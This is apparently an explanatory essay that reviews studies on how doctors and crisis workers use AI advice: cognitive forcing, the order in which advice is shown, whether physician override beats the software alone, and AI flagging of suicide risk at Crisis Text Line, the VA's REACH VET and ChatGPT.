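Before AI advice existed, doctors used checklists and deliberate pauses to prevent diagnostic mistakes. These are forms of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they settle on an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to lower the carbohydrate content. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but in a quarter of the questions it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates.

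Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others got one of three forcing designs, which required them to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw the suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient to remove only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those with a forcing design and 49% for people without any AI. The forcing designs therefore reversed less than half of the drop in accuracy caused by the wrong advice. The experiment found no significant difference between the three designs.

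Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, participants chose correctly 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions with wrong advice, it must have lowered accuracy by about 5 points on the rest. If the AI had been wrong less than a quarter of the time, forcing would probably have lowered overall accuracy.

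Participants also did worst with wrong advice when they liked and trusted the system most. A hospital that lets its doctors choose the screen they like most may therefore get the one that protects them least against wrong advice.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports a later experiment with more encouraging results. Trainee teachers in China worked through 12 classroom problems, each with AI advice that was right for half the problems and misleading for the other half. For each problem, they chose a teaching plan and the reason for it. In one, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading advice described the silence as a sign that the pupil was not engaged. One group recorded an answer before seeing the advice and could then change it, while the other group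 saw the advice first.

| | Judged first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer with misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right answer with good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the advice was misleading, the trainees who judged first did about as well as a third group that had no AI. They also seem to have lost little when the advice was good, since the one-point difference in the last row could easily be chance. Taken at face value, these figures imply that judging first is better whenever more than about 6% of the advice is wrong. But the experiment was too small to rule out a loss of roughly 12 points with good advice. If the loss were that large, judging first would be better only if at least about 40% of the advice were wrong.

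### Heart sounds and an AI that gets worse

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

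Judging first did not improve performance. In the last block, the AI was always wrong, so physicians could be right only by disagreeing with it. Those who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The study had only 48 physicians, 38% of them still in training, so the gap is weak evidence that judging first does harm. But it is hard to reconcile with the large benefit that Yan found.

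The quality of the first judgment might explain part of the difference. Judging first gives a person something to compare the advice with, but it doesn't make the first judgment right. The trainee teachers could reread a written description that contradicted the misleading advice. In the last block of the heart-sound study, the researchers mismatched the sounds and the visual cues, so many physicians may have started with a wrong answer or had little confidence in a right one.

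The physicians also had more reason to trust their AI. It was right 90% of the time at first, while the teachers' AI was right only half the time. A physician who judged first would have seen the AI contradict her in the early cases, probably often when she was wrong. She may have learned to defer to it and kept doing so after the AI had failed. Another possibility, which Yan suggests, is that people become attached to an answer once they have recorded it. That would help a physician whose first answer was right but hurt one whose first answer was wrong. Neither experiment measured these mechanisms.

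Judging first also deals with only one case at a time, so a hospital would need to compare the recorded first judgments with the AI's advice over many cases to see whether the AI is failing. With the accuracies from the earlier example (80% for the doctor and 90% for the AI), the two disagree in 26% of cases. If the AI's accuracy falls to 50%, they disagree in half. The doctor may not notice the change, but a program that counts disagreements across the hospital could detect it within days. Neely suggests slipping known errors into the work and measuring how many the reviewers catch.

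Whether people have time to form their own judgment before seeing the software's advice depends on how far ahead of them the software is. In Copenhagen, it was ahead of the dispatcher by about 20 seconds. Hiding the alert until the dispatcher had decided would have removed that lead, and Buçinca's 30-second wait would have been longer than the lead. A doctor choosing drug doses in intensive care usually has to form a view anyway, so recording it first, as the Imperial physicians did, may add only a few seconds.

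### Whether the AI or the doctor should go first

Showing the AI's advice second may even be a disadvantage when the AI is usually right. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. In the study, 70 American physicians diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to work as a colleague. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, then pasted their answers into the system and could revise them. In both groups, the AI could also list its points of agreement and disagreement with the physician and criticise each diagnosis.

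Physicians scored 75% before using the AI, 82% when it gave a second opinion, and 85% when they saw its analysis first. The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance. However, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most in an emergency, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who got it as a second opinion (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

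This doesn't contradict the experiment with trainee teachers. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's analysis, and it scored 87% on its own, so physicians usually gained by being influenced. When the AI gave a second opinion, scores on these decisions rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Because so much of the advice was good, the trial is weak evidence of how well either order protects a doctor from bad advice. One physician in the group that saw the AI first did catch the AI saying that a patient had a fever when the case did not mention one. The patient's temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), just below the usual threshold.

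The doctor's diagnosis can also influence the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had read them first, but in only 3% when it had not. This happened even though Everett and colleagues had told the AI to disregard the physician's answers while making its own analysis. An AI that reads the doctor's diagnosis first may repeat her mistake, and she may take its agreement as confirmation. Software can avoid this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's answer, even if the doctor sees that analysis only after giving her own answer.

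Cases took an average of 631 seconds when the AI answered first and 688 seconds when the physician did, a difference that could be due to chance. Six physicians who were supposed to answer first did not always follow the instructions. Excluding them raises the physician-first average to 723 seconds, and the gap of about a minute and a half is then statistically significant. That extra time is acceptable for a patient with suspected sepsis, but not for one whose heart has stopped. The total time also matters, since cases took more than ten minutes on average in either order.

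### Lists of diagnoses and step-by-step explanations

Doctors may also find it easier to catch a mistake if the AI shows its reasoning. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. A control group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis.

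Radiologists with step-by-step explanations were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the control group, 7.2 points more often than those with a single diagnosis and 9.7 points more often than those with a list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to spot and correct the AI's errors. The figures on how often they followed the advice give only partial support for this:

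| Format | Average length | AI's first diagnosis right | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 63 words | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 209 words | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 189 words | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation that came with the diagnosis was itself correct.

Compared with a single diagnosis, a step-by-step explanation mostly made radiologists more willing to accept right advice. They followed wrong advice about as often with either. The explanation reduced errors of commission only in comparison with a list of five diagnoses, which had unusually bad results. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list looks complete, so doctors may stop considering diagnoses that are not on it. This is a reason for caution, because doctors often work from such lists themselves.

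The comparison is also not quite fair. GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step, so the radiologists who saw that format had better advice. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, accuracy was 90% with a single diagnosis, 96% with a list and 94% with a step-by-step explanation, so the advantage of explaining step by step disappeared. This excludes the cases in which the format could have mattered most, and the step-by-step format kept its advantage in another analysis that adjusted for the quality of the advice. But the AI gave a wrong diagnosis in only four of the 20 cases in that format, which is too few to show that explanations help doctors catch errors. There was no clear sign that explanations did so in the Imperial eye-tracking study either.

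At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a step-by-step explanation takes about 47 seconds to read, roughly half a minute longer than the single diagnosis. A radiologist usually has time for that, even with an urgent scan, but a dispatcher talking to a frightened caller does not.

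## Whether a doctor who can override does better than the software alone

All of these remedies leave the final decision with the doctor. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Baker-Butler and two colleagues argue that this arrangement will soon make care worse. Once software consistently outperforms doctors at a task, they write, having doctors correct it "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They expect software to be ready to work without a doctor in some clinical workflows by 2030, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Two of the four have a financial interest in AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. But their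 argument rests on simple arithmetic that anyone can check.

### A hundred invented cases

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the software is right in 90 of 100 cases and the doctor in 80, with independent errors. The result then depends on what the doctor does when they disagree. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, estimated this from ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on tasks ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting faked videos. People who disagreed with correct AI advice adopted it only 34% of the time. When the advice was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. Applied to the 100 cases and rounded, those rates give:

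| First judgments | Cases | Right if the software decides | Right if the doctor has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Only the software right | 18 | 18 | 6 |
| Only the doctor right | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **90** | **84** |

The doctor catches six of the software's errors but rejects its correct advice 12 times. She is right more often with the software's help than without it, but less often than the software alone. A hospital that counted only the errors she caught would conclude that her oversight was working well.

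To do as well as the software while still catching six errors, she would have to accept 12 of the 18 correct recommendations she disagrees with, instead of six. She would have to be able to tell when the software is wrong, because simply overriding less often would also let more errors through. If she can't tell, she should always defer to the software in this example, since it is right in 18 of the 26 disagreements.

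Real doctors show the same pattern in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). Forty-six dermatology doctors each answered 16 exam-style questions, then saw an answer with cited sources from an AI system called CORA and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The reported counts imply that CORA alone was right 644 times out of 736, or 87.5%. The doctors were right in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, but they were wrong in 67 cases where CORA was right.

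These doctors judged the advice better than Berger's participants did. They adopted correct advice in 64% of the cases where they had been wrong, and kept 65% of their right answers when the advice was wrong. They relied mainly on whether the cited sources seemed to support CORA's answer. This was a good clue on average, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found support and on 66% of the others. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when no source did.

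### Pooled studies of doctors and software

Emanuel and colleagues rely partly on an older meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When the AI was better than the people, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone, and when the people were better, it did 0.46 better than the people alone.

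Two tasks from one study in the meta-analysis illustrate the difference. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people alone were 55% accurate, and people with the AI were 69% accurate. On bird photographs, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. However, results varied greatly between experiments, and many participants were students or online workers, so the averages are a poor guide to how any particular group of doctors would perform.

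A 2025 meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues is closer to the question, because all 52 of its studies were clinical. As Medical Economics quotes it, teams of doctors and AI beat neither the AI alone nor the better of the two. Emanuel and colleagues cite this in support of their view, but it doesn't show that the teams did worse than the AI alone. If a team only matches the software, the hospital has used a doctor's time without making care more or less accurate. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which also summarises the meta-analysis, adds that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other.

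*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 121 reported benefits from combining people and AI. These benefits were mostly in comparison with people working alone, and they included faster work and greater user acceptance, so the review conflicts less with the conclusion above than it first appears to. A study of the doctor in the table would also count as positive, because her accuracy rises from 80% to 84%. Strong and colleagues warn against treating the 121 as an estimate of how well such teams work.

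There is little pooled evidence on language models in particular. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies. In the two that measured overall diagnostic or management scores, doctors scored about five points higher when they had a model. In studies that also tested the model alone, doctors with a model did not always do better than it did.

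Doctors may add more when they edit a draft than when they choose between answers. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared explanations of end-of-life care for use in intensive care. An estimated 85% of ratings were 4 or higher for AI drafts that a doctor had revised, compared with 65% for explanations by doctors alone and 53% for unrevised AI drafts. In Vaccaro's meta-analysis, too, combinations of people and AI did better on tasks that involved creating something than on decisions, which are what most emergency proposals call for.

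### Trials with language models

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases. The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure why doctors failed to benefit. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

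Everett and colleagues reused Goh's cases and scoring in their trial of GPT-4 as a colleague, described earlier. Doctors with that system scored almost as well as the AI alone, and the gap was small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that much of the loss in Goh's trial came from how the doctors used the software rather than from their having the final say.

In a larger trial with a newer model, doctors with access to AI still scored below leading models working alone. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, since updated to cover models from 2026), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues had 101 American generalists each write treatment plans for six cases, drawn from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. The generalists handled two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tools they liked. Access to AI raised their scores, but when they used it, they averaged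 only 1.8 exchanges with it and left many of its good recommendations out of their plans.

If the doctors had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' plans or GPT-5.4's alone, so the doctors knew useful things that the model had missed. The scoring may also exaggerate the doctors' shortfall, because it strictly penalised anything missing from the written plan, including counselling and follow-up, which doctors may do without writing down. Most of the cases were not urgent, so the trial is weak evidence of what doctors would do in an emergency.

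Epocrates reports a much wider gap from another study, in which an OpenAI reasoning model scored 89% on treatment planning and doctors using GPT-4 scored 41%. Those doctors had an older model and could not accept or reject the better model's advice, so the gap does not measure how much overriding lowers scores.

### What accuracy scores leave out

In most of these studies, someone had already taken the patient's history and selected the important findings. An anonymous commenter on the blog of Prasad, a doctor, argues that this leaves the doctor with nothing to correct. At the bedside, she might notice that the record is wrong or that the patient looks much sicker than the measurements indicate. Li and Wang (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* that in live ultrasound scanning, the person holding the probe even chooses which images the software receives.

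Suppose the software in the invented example lacks bedside information and is right in only 80 of 100 cases, the same as the doctor. Each is then right in 16 cases where the other is wrong. If the doctor responds to disagreement exactly as before, she catches about 13 errors and rejects about 11 correct recommendations, for a total of 82 right answers. That is two more than the software gets alone, whereas in the table the same habits led to six fewer.

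In the radiology experiment described earlier, knowing the patient's context improved performance, which is some evidence that bedside information helps. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model outperformed two experienced doctors at diagnosing real emergency patients in Boston. Although the cases were real, the test used written records, so it compared how well the model and the doctors read a chart and didn't measure what a doctor could learn by examining the patient.

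Better scores may also fail to help patients. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. This is a good reason to distrust scores as a measure of care, though the trial tested AI support, not AI alone. Ranji calls for comparisons in real care that measure patient outcomes. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and that liability and regulation make live tests difficult.

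Another objection is that average accuracy hides rare, severe errors. In the table, the doctor's six catches would prevent more harm than her 12 mistaken rejections caused if the errors she caught would have been, on average, more than twice as harmful as the rejections. Wu and colleagues found that following a model's recommendations could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

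Whether doctors catch these errors is less clear. The physicians in the Imperial simulation refused most of the extreme doses, but those were easy to spot. More than 80% of the severe errors in Wu's study were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test, and an omission leaves nothing on the screen that looks wrong. Doctors with AI also did worse than the leading models alone in Wu's study, even though its scoring gave more weight to severe errors.

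Some people may want a doctor in charge even if she makes care slightly less accurate. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that doctors "have to be in the loop", and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want treatment from a language model. He may be right, but his opinion isn't evidence of what patients prefer. Strong and colleagues found that studies often discussed accountability but rarely tested it. Someone can also be responsible for decisions without approving each one, as the head of a hospital laboratory is for thousands of machine-run tests.

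Both sides use loss of skill as an argument. Emanuel and colleagues expect doctors who rely on AI to get worse, which would make their overrides less useful. If the doctor's own accuracy in the first example fell from 80% to 70%, the team's total would drop from 84 to about 78. Their critics can reply that this is a reason to keep doctors practising, since someone has to take over when the software fails. Medical Economics reports a loss of skill among endoscopists who had used AI during colonoscopies. Strong and colleagues found little other evidence of it, and none of the studies they reviewed had systematically tracked doctors' skills over time.

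### Dividing cases between the doctor and the machine

The software can decide the cases in which it is confident and pass the rest to a doctor. Suppose it is confident in 70 of 100 cases and right in 68 of them, but right in only 22 of the other 30. If the doctor would be right in 23 of those 30, dividing the cases gives 91 right answers, compared with 90 for the software alone. If those cases are hard for her too and she gets only 20 right, the total falls to 88. Dividing cases improves accuracy only if the doctor does better than the software on the cases it passes to her. Even if accuracy doesn't improve, she has 30 cases to consider instead of 100, which could help on a busy night.

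The model by Amin and colleagues also implies that some decisions should be made by the person, some by the machine and some by both, depending on how much their information overlaps and whether the person allows for the overlap. For instance, it would make sense to pass a case to the doctor when an examination could reveal something that isn't in the record.

The doctor who receives the case also matters. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, AI support raised the share of correct stroke treatment decisions from 60% to 85% among non-specialists and from 67% to 83% among junior specialists. Expert specialists showed no significant gain. A hospital that passes difficult stroke cases to whoever is free may get little benefit unless that doctor also sees the AI's advice.

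Only three of the 106 experiments in Vaccaro's meta-analysis assigned parts of a task to people and AI in advance. In those three, people and AI together did better on average than either alone, by 0.22 standard deviations, but the difference could be due to chance. A hospital can also divide work by type of decision. Medical Economics describes a 2023 trial in which a voice-based AI adjusted insulin for people with type 2 diabetes. These patients reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days when doctors made the adjustments. Unlike most emergencies, adjusting insulin is a narrow task that leaves time to correct mistakes.

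The confirmation procedure described earlier, in which a second person breaks ties between the first person and the AI, is another way to divide the work. In Berger's ten datasets it was more accurate than giving people AI advice every time, by about 4.5 points on average. Tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the ties where it was right, but overruled it in only 47% of those where it was wrong. At those rates, the procedure would get about 89 of the 100 invented cases right, five more than the doctor in the table and one fewer than the software alone. It would catch only four of the software's errors, while the doctor catches six, so it may be the worse choice if those errors are severe. Across the datasets, it also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

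When software passes on only the cases it is unsure about, nobody sees its confident mistakes. In the example, that means two wrong answers among the 70 cases it keeps. Wu and colleagues write that language models cannot reliably signal when they are uncertain, so the real number could be higher. A hospital could also send doctors a random sample of the confident cases, without showing them the software's answers. If doctors judged one in ten, they would have seven more cases per hundred. The hospital could then estimate how often the software was confidently wrong, and its doctors would still get some practice on ordinary cases.

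## Who decides to send help when software flags a suicide risk

Software now scans medical records, chatbot conversations and messages to crisis lines for signs that someone may attempt suicide. When it flags someone, a counsellor, clinician or reviewer decides what to do. They can keep talking, contact someone the person trusts, send a mobile crisis team (mental health workers who travel to the person), or call the emergency services, which in the US often means the police. A false alarm about a cardiac arrest mostly wastes an ambulance trip, but one about suicide can also harm the person, who may not want help.

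A missed emergency can be fatal. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts, and who later died by suicide. Sending police to someone who is in no immediate danger also does harm. The visit can frighten them, turn violent or end in a forced hospital stay. A person who gets such a visit after confiding in a counsellor may tell nobody the next time.

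### Moving a texter up the queue

Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message, uses software to decide whom to answer first. It counts texters as being at imminent risk if they want to die, have a specific plan and the means to carry it out, and intend to do so soon. According to Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, their number peaks between midnight and 4 a.m.

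The first version of the software looked for a few alarming words. Nancy Lublin, who led Crisis Text Line, explains in Mack Institute's *This Nonprofit Is Using AI to Power 24/7 Counseling* that it sent people to the top of the queue even when they wrote that they were not suicidal, because their messages contained the word "suicidal". A later model learned from conversations that counsellors had labelled as about suicide. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* reports that this model identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk, and that the charity could answer 94% of high-risk texters within five minutes. These figures date from shortly after December 2017, and the source does not give the share of flags that were false.

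False alarms matter less when software reorders a queue of texters than when it prompts someone to send an ambulance. Suppose 60 people are waiting and a counsellor becomes free every 30 seconds, so the last person waits half an hour. The software moves ten people to the front, of whom only four are at high risk. All ten get an answer within five minutes, and nobody else waits more than five minutes longer than before. Any high-risk texters the software missed lose the most, because they also move back.

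The software changes only the order in which texters are answered. In an interview carried by Tri States Public Radio (2020), Lublin said that a volunteer with about 30 hours of training answers the texter, while paid supervisors with master's degrees watch every conversation. Someone already talking to the texter therefore quickly corrects a wrong flag.

Sorting can save far more time where staff would otherwise read messages in order of arrival. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that Crisis Message Detector 1, a Stanford system that picks out worrying messages from patients, cut waiting times from ten hours to under ten minutes. Waiting time isn't all that matters, but ten hours is too long for someone in immediate danger.

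### Flagging veterans for a phone call

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has a much slower programme called REACH VET. Once a month, a statistical model estimates every patient's risk of suicide from their medical records and flags the highest-scoring 0.1% at each VA facility. A coordinator passes the names to clinicians, who review each patient's treatment and get in touch. According to *The Veterans Health Administration REACH VET Program*, clinicians have two weeks to do this and are advised to tell the patient about the flag unless there is a reason not to. A VA official told Government Executive (2025) that clinicians have no script, but typically explain that the veteran is at elevated risk and ask what would help. The software proposes the review and the conversation, and the clinician and the veteran decide on any further action.

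At first, many of these conversations did not take place. Clinicians reached about 32% of the flagged veterans in March 2017 and 61% by December 2018 (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*). Later figures in McCarthy's *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* imply that they reached about 88% by September 2021.

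It is hard to measure whether the programme helps, because people tend to enter the list at a bad time and improve afterwards with or without a call. McCarthy's team therefore compared how flagged veterans changed over six months with changes in veterans just below the cut-off and in similar groups from before the programme began. Flagged veterans had fewer psychiatric admissions and were more likely to get a new safety plan, a written list of steps to take in a crisis. The share with a documented suicide attempt also fell more than expected, by two percentage points before adjustment for age and sex and about five after, so the size of this benefit is uncertain.

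The programme had no measurable effect on deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed veterans for up to two years and again found no measurable effect. Their two-year result is compatible with a range from 32% fewer suicides to 24% more. They estimate that detecting a 10% difference over one year would take about 1.4 million patients, so the programme may save some lives even if no study can detect it.

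The VA has flagged more than 130,000 veterans since 2017, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025), which also reports criticism of how the programme treats women. A new model replaced the original in June 2025. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* says the new model identifies more cases and performs equitably across demographic groups. All the evaluations discussed above are of the original model.

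### Why most flags are false

In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) applied the original REACH VET model to five months of records from 2018. In an average month, the VA had 6.28 million patients, and 179 of them died by suicide within 30 days. The model flagged 6,276 patients, of whom between three and four died by suicide in that time, or about one in 1,850. The other 98% of the deaths were among patients it had not flagged.

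The model had some value, since flagged patients were 19 times as likely to die by suicide as the others. But there were only 179 suicides, so a list of 6,276 patients would be wrong about 97% of them even if it included everyone who died.

A shorter list would not solve the problem unless the model were extremely accurate. Suppose a much better model flags 90% of the patients who would die by suicide within a month and correctly clears 99% of everyone else. Among a million VA patients, about 29 would die by suicide in that month. The model would flag 26 of them, along with about 10,000 patients who would not, so only about one in 386 flagged patients would die by suicide within the month.

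Whether a flag counts as true also depends on which outcome is counted. When Harris and colleagues counted suicide attempts as well as deaths, 5.2% of the flagged veterans (about one in 19) had one or the other within 30 days. A clinician phoning the people on the list will therefore often reach someone who needs help, even though very few of them would have died that month. GAO (2022), the US government's auditor, found that REACH VET identified veterans whom other screening programmes had not flagged.

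### Choosing a response to fit the odds

At odds of one in 386, sending the police to everyone on the list would be indefensible, but so would ignoring the 26 people in danger. A system that can only send help or do nothing has to choose between these. Milder responses provide a way out because each has its own threshold. The values below are invented, with the harm of an unnecessary phone call set at 1:

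| Response | Harm if unnecessary | Benefit if needed | Worth doing if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call from a clinician | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Police visit | 100 | 2,000 | 4.8% |

A flag with a 0.26% chance of being true justifies a call from a clinician but not a police visit. If 80% of the people in danger tell the clinician about a specific plan, and 2% of the others say something that sounds like one, that leaves 21 people in danger and 200 others. The risk in this group is 9.5%, which is high enough to justify a visit, and the police make 221 visits instead of 10,026.

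A police visit may still not be the best choice, because the clinician should count only the benefit it adds to a milder response. If a friend is already on the way, that added benefit might be 500 rather than 2,000. The threshold for also sending the police then rises to 17%, and the clinician should rely on the friend and stay on the phone. If the person has already hurt themselves, there is no time for these steps, and the risk is so high that the clinician should call an ambulance immediately.

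The 80% is probably too high. McCarthy reports that 72% of suicides among VA patients were by those whose questionnaire answers had indicated no suicidal thoughts. If clinicians learned no more from a phone call than from that questionnaire, they would identify only seven of the 26. A clinician who hears nothing alarming should therefore still offer another appointment, which costs little and gives the patient another chance to talk.

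### ChatGPT's alerts to friends and parents

More than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, according to an estimate in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes an earlier procedure. Staff reviewed the conversations of users who were planning to harm others, but ChatGPT directed suicidal users to helplines such as 988 in the US and Samaritans in the UK, so only the user could act on a suicide risk.

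In May 2026 OpenAI added a response between a helpline number and an emergency call. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that adult users can name one person who agrees to receive alerts about them. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start talking to them. Trained staff then review the case, and OpenAI alerts the contact only if the staff approve. The message says that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in, but includes none of the conversation.

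In OpenAI's arrangement, a reviewer who is a stranger to the user must approve an alert before a friend is asked to respond. A false alarm leads to an awkward conversation and some loss of privacy, which is much less harmful than a police visit. But the review takes time, with OpenAI aiming for under an hour, and the friend may then be asleep or far away. The arrangement therefore suits someone whose risk is building better than someone about to act. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that in the most serious cases, ChatGPT directs people to seek emergency help themselves.

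OpenAI has given a target for how quickly staff review conversations but no figures on how often they meet it. Spending five minutes on one conversation from each of a million users every week would take more than 2,000 full-time reviewers. The software therefore has to rule out nearly all of these conversations before anyone sees them. Trusted Contact needs fewer reviewers because it covers only people who have signed up. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of staff who cannot keep up with disturbing messages.

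Few users may have named a contact. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. When an NPR producer opened a new account, nothing prompted her to name a contact, and when she asked about the feature, ChatGPT at first replied that it might belong to another app. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% at responding safely in suicide and self-harm cases, but that figure measures the chatbot's replies to users, not whether the right people get an alert.

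For teenagers, the alerts go to a parent whose account is linked to theirs. In August 2026, OpenAI promised stronger protections for users under 18 in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. In October, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that its testers had explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and that no parent received an alert. Fowler (2026), who works with the institute, reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that some of these conversations lasted an hour.

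*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) gives the result as a ratio, which makes it look even worse. Not every prompt should trigger an alert, so two in 450 is not a detection rate. The new accounts triggered no alerts at all, which is better evidence of a problem.

OpenAI replied that alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests may have ended before then. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese article about a Reuters report. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links the accounts on the evening she becomes worried may get no warning that night.

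### What crisis workers and people at risk want

A former dispatcher writing for Police1, an American news site for police, argues that a chatbot should not phone the emergency services by itself or without the user's knowledge. The chatbot often has no reliable address, so the call may reach the wrong centre, and the dispatcher may have no number to ring back. It may also mistake a dark joke or a song lyric for a suicide note.

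The dispatcher would rather have the chatbot offer to connect the user to a crisis counsellor. The counsellor would get a short summary of the conversation and could keep talking with the user, bring in a mobile crisis team or call 911. This lets someone who can ask questions first decide whether to send help. But the user has to accept the offer, and those in the greatest danger may refuse.

Some people at risk want to make part of the decision in advance by choosing a contact while they are thinking clearly. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that she and her colleagues heard this in focus groups with people who have suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, was more doubtful about the idea for people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. She said that people seriously considering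 suicide often believe they are a burden on others, and that a chatbot can't replace a trained clinician who helps them work out whom to contact.

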